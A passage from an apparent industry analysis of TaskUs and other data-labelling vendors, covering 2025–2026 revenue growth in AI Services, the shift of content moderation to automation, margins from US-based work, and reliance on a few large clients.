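| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +45.9% | +18.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +36.1% | +4.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +25.8% | −12.3% |

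The 2025 rates come from TaskUs (2025) and the company's full-year release. AI Services was still growing at 60.8% in the third quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *TaskUs Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

Growth at TaskUs's AI Services slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, so the larger size of the business doesn't fully explain the slowdown. The growth rates imply that AI Services earned about $45.5 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $52.5 million in the second, which means its increase from a year earlier fell from $16.4 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $13.6 million in the second.

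TaskUs chief executive Bryce Maddock expected the end of some projects to hold back AI Services in the third quarter, and its growth to exceed 30% again in the fourth, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Taskus Inc Earnings Call* (2026). TaskUs reported in November that its total third-quarter revenue rose 5.4% to $314.7 million, which was $12.7 million above the top of its forecast. It had also beaten its forecasts in the two previous quarters, so its short-term forecasts seem cautious.

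### Robots and self-driving cars

Preference labelling explains little of this growth. In the first quarter, existing clients contributed more than 80% of it, led by a company that makes self-driving vehicles. TaskUs collects data and maps for such companies, helps their vehicles remotely and sends people to roadside emergencies. Maddock said that the work for self-driving cars consisted of collecting and labelling data five to seven years ago and now includes running the vehicles' daily operations.

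Robotics is at the earlier stage. TaskUs records people doing everyday tasks from their own point of view, for example with a head-mounted camera, so that robots can learn to imitate the movements. It has opened a laboratory in Noida, India, where staff collect, label and check data for a developer of household robots. It also gathers recordings through TaskVerse, its crowd platform.

In May, Maddock expected revenue from self-driving and robotics clients to more than triple in 2026. A small group of clients growing at that rate could account for all of the growth in AI Services. If they had provided 15% of its revenue in 2025 and their spending tripled while everyone else's stayed the same, the whole line would grow by 30%. (The 15% is invented, and some of these clients' money may go to customer support instead.)

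TaskUs also competes with the big data vendors for work from developers of large language models. But Maddock admitted that it had done less well than he had hoped in what he called the "expert answer" market, where rivals had built businesses worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars by recruiting specialists. He said this had never been the company's core business. He was explaining to investors why robotics would go better, which gave him a reason to draw a sharp contrast. Still, chief executives rarely volunteer that they fell short in a market, and his account fits the growth of Mercor and Handshake.

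### Moderators and the software that replaces them

TaskUs's largest client, a social media company, is automating much of the content moderation it buys. Its spending with TaskUs fell about 22% in the second quarter of 2026, and TaskUs's Trust and Safety revenue fell to $67.1 million. Maddock expected the decline to continue for the rest of the year and hoped it would level off in 2027. He attributed the fall at this client to cost-cutting as well as automation.

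Some of the spending on moderation first moved to TaskUs's AI Services. When a client automates part of its moderation, it needs people to help build the model, test its decisions and update it when the rules change, and TaskUs counts this as AI work. In the second quarter, several of these projects ended at other social media companies and at the largest client, which had already stopped paying for some of its moderation. This reduced AI Services revenue.

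Revenue moves between the two lines, so their separate growth rates are misleading. Their combined revenue was $137.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 17% more than a year earlier. In the second quarter it was $133.2 million, only about 3% more than a year earlier, although AI Services alone grew 26%.

GlobalLogic's raters feared a similar sequence when they learned that their ratings might train an automatic rater. Moderation is probably easier to automate than preference labelling, because its rules are written down and change less often than models do. But TaskUs's floors lost work to software, and nothing in the company's results suggests that the work went to better-qualified people.

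### More revenue and a lower margin

In early 2026, clients asked TaskUs to do an unusual amount of AI work in the United States. This raised the company's revenue but lowered its profit margin, because American staff cost more and it can't raise its prices by the same proportion.

In an invented example, a floor in the Philippines charges $12 an hour and spends $7.20 on labour and other direct costs, while an American floor charges $40 and spends $34. The Philippine floor keeps $4.80 an hour, or 40% of what it charges, and the American one keeps $6, or 15%. The table shows what happens when a tenth of the hours move to the United States.

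| | All 100 hours in the Philippines | 10 of the 100 hours in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,200 | $1,480 |
| Left after direct costs | $480 | $492 |
| Margin | 40% | 33% |

Revenue rises by 23% and the vendor makes slightly more money, although nobody has done any extra hours of work.

TaskUs's actual margins have moved in the same direction. Its adjusted EBITDA margin, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items as a share of revenue, fell from 21.3% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19.1% a year later. Its second-quarter margin fell from 22.1% to 18.7%, according to TaskUs. The company also blames annual pay rises, new offices and investment in AI. It doesn't say how much each cause contributed, so the American work could account for most of the fall or only a small part.

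Maddock said clients want the work done in the United States because they like to start new projects close to their own operations, some data needs people who know the culture, and someone has to be nearby when a delivery robot gets stuck. He expects part of the work to move abroad later, as content moderation did. By the second quarter, new contracts already involved more work outside the United States.

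The first two reasons also apply to preference labelling. A developer that is still rewriting its guidelines every week benefits from raters who work the same hours as its researchers. Once the guidelines settle, a cheaper floor abroad becomes more attractive. American generalists therefore compete with floors abroad as well as with specialists and software.

### Appen and Teleperformance

Other listed companies provide less evidence. Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in data labelling, relies mainly on crowd workers. The Information reports that Appen increasingly sells to Chinese developers, and that other data vendors also look for business in new countries or offer consulting to large companies when their main customers spend less.

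Appen's move shows that a vendor can replace lost customers without changing what it sells. Forbes's estimate of Chinese spending covers only American vendors, so it presumably excludes Appen's sales. If Chinese developers still want large crowds of generalists, demand may have moved to China as well as to experts. Appen's total revenue wouldn't show whether this happened, because it would combine sales to departing and new clients.

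Teleperformance, a French company best known for its call centres, also labels data. Its *Q3 2026 Revenue* (2026) confirmed the company's targets for profit margin and cash flow for the year but revised its revenue outlook because of developments in its industry. This is weak evidence about raters, because call centres make up so much of the business that even a rapid change in demand for labels would barely affect total revenue.

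### Floors compared with expert marketplaces

The next table sets TaskUs beside the large private vendors. The half-year figures for TaskUs combine its first two quarters.

| Company | How it organises the work | Period | Revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskUs, AI Services only | Managed floors and some freelancers | First half of 2026 | $128 million | 31% on a year earlier |
| Mercor | Expert marketplace | First half of 2026 | $614 million | More than in all of 2025 |
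| Scale AI, whole company | Crowd platform, plus AI applications | 2025 | Just under $1 billion | Up to 15% on 2024 |
| Surge AI | Crowd platform | 2024 | $1.2 billion | No comparable figure |

TaskUs as a whole had revenue of $615 million in the first half of 2026, almost exactly as much as Mercor. After direct costs, which are mostly pay, TaskUs had $216 million left and Mercor about $205 million. TaskUs employed more than 63,000 people, while Mercor had around 30,000 active contractors a week, most of them probably part-time.

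The difference in growth is much larger. AI Services earned about $30 million more than in the first half of 2025. Mercor must have added at least $307 million if it earned no more than half of its 2025 revenue in the first six months of that year, which is a safe assumption for a company growing so quickly.

These figures support the claim that most of the new money has gone to experts, but not the stronger claim that experts have taken work away from managed floors. TaskUs missed the chance to win expert projects, but its AI revenue rose in every quarter, and the work it lost was moderation.

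TaskUs is a small part of this market and can't represent all floors. Its AI Services revenue of $256 million a year would be less than 4% of the estimated $7 billion that developers spend with vendors, even if all of it came from judging chatbot answers. Sama's collapse shows that other floors have done far worse. Floors that depend on language-model developers may also have had a different year from one that works for robot makers.

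TaskUs also reports freelancers and full-time employees together. Maddock presents having both as an advantage, because the company can use whichever suits a project. But the joint reporting makes it hard to compare floors with crowds, since growth in AI Services could come entirely from TaskVerse's freelancers. Scale's total has a similar problem because it includes AI applications.

Revenue is also a poor guide to how many people are working. TaskUs had 65,500 staff at the end of 2025 and 63,200 six months later, while its quarterly revenue rose slightly between the first and second quarters of 2026. The company attributed the first part of the decline in staff mainly to seasonal factors. A shift to more expensive American work, or automation, would also let revenue rise while staff numbers fell.

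### A few large clients

TaskUs had about 200 clients at the end of 2025, but 20 of them provided 75% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. It also became more dependent on its ten largest clients, whose share of revenue rose to 63% from 57% a year earlier. The largest client's share fell from 26% to 24% over the same period, but the combined share of the next nine rose from 31% to 39%.

TaskUs's revenue grew by 5% in the second quarter, held back by its largest client, which spent 22% less than a year earlier. That client had provided 26% of revenue a year earlier, so the decline took almost six percentage points off the company's growth. Revenue from all other clients rose by about 15%, adding 11 points. Sama had no comparable group of other clients when Meta left. Mercor is at least as exposed as TaskUs, because nearly all its revenue comes from model developers.

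When so few buyers matter, a vendor's revenue can also hold steady while demand falls. TaskUs expects its largest client to buy from fewer vendors in the next few years and to give the remaining ones a bigger share. Suppose a client splits $400 million a year equally among four vendors, then automates half the work and keeps only two of them. Those two still receive $100 million each, so their accounts show no fall in demand, while the other two lose the client.
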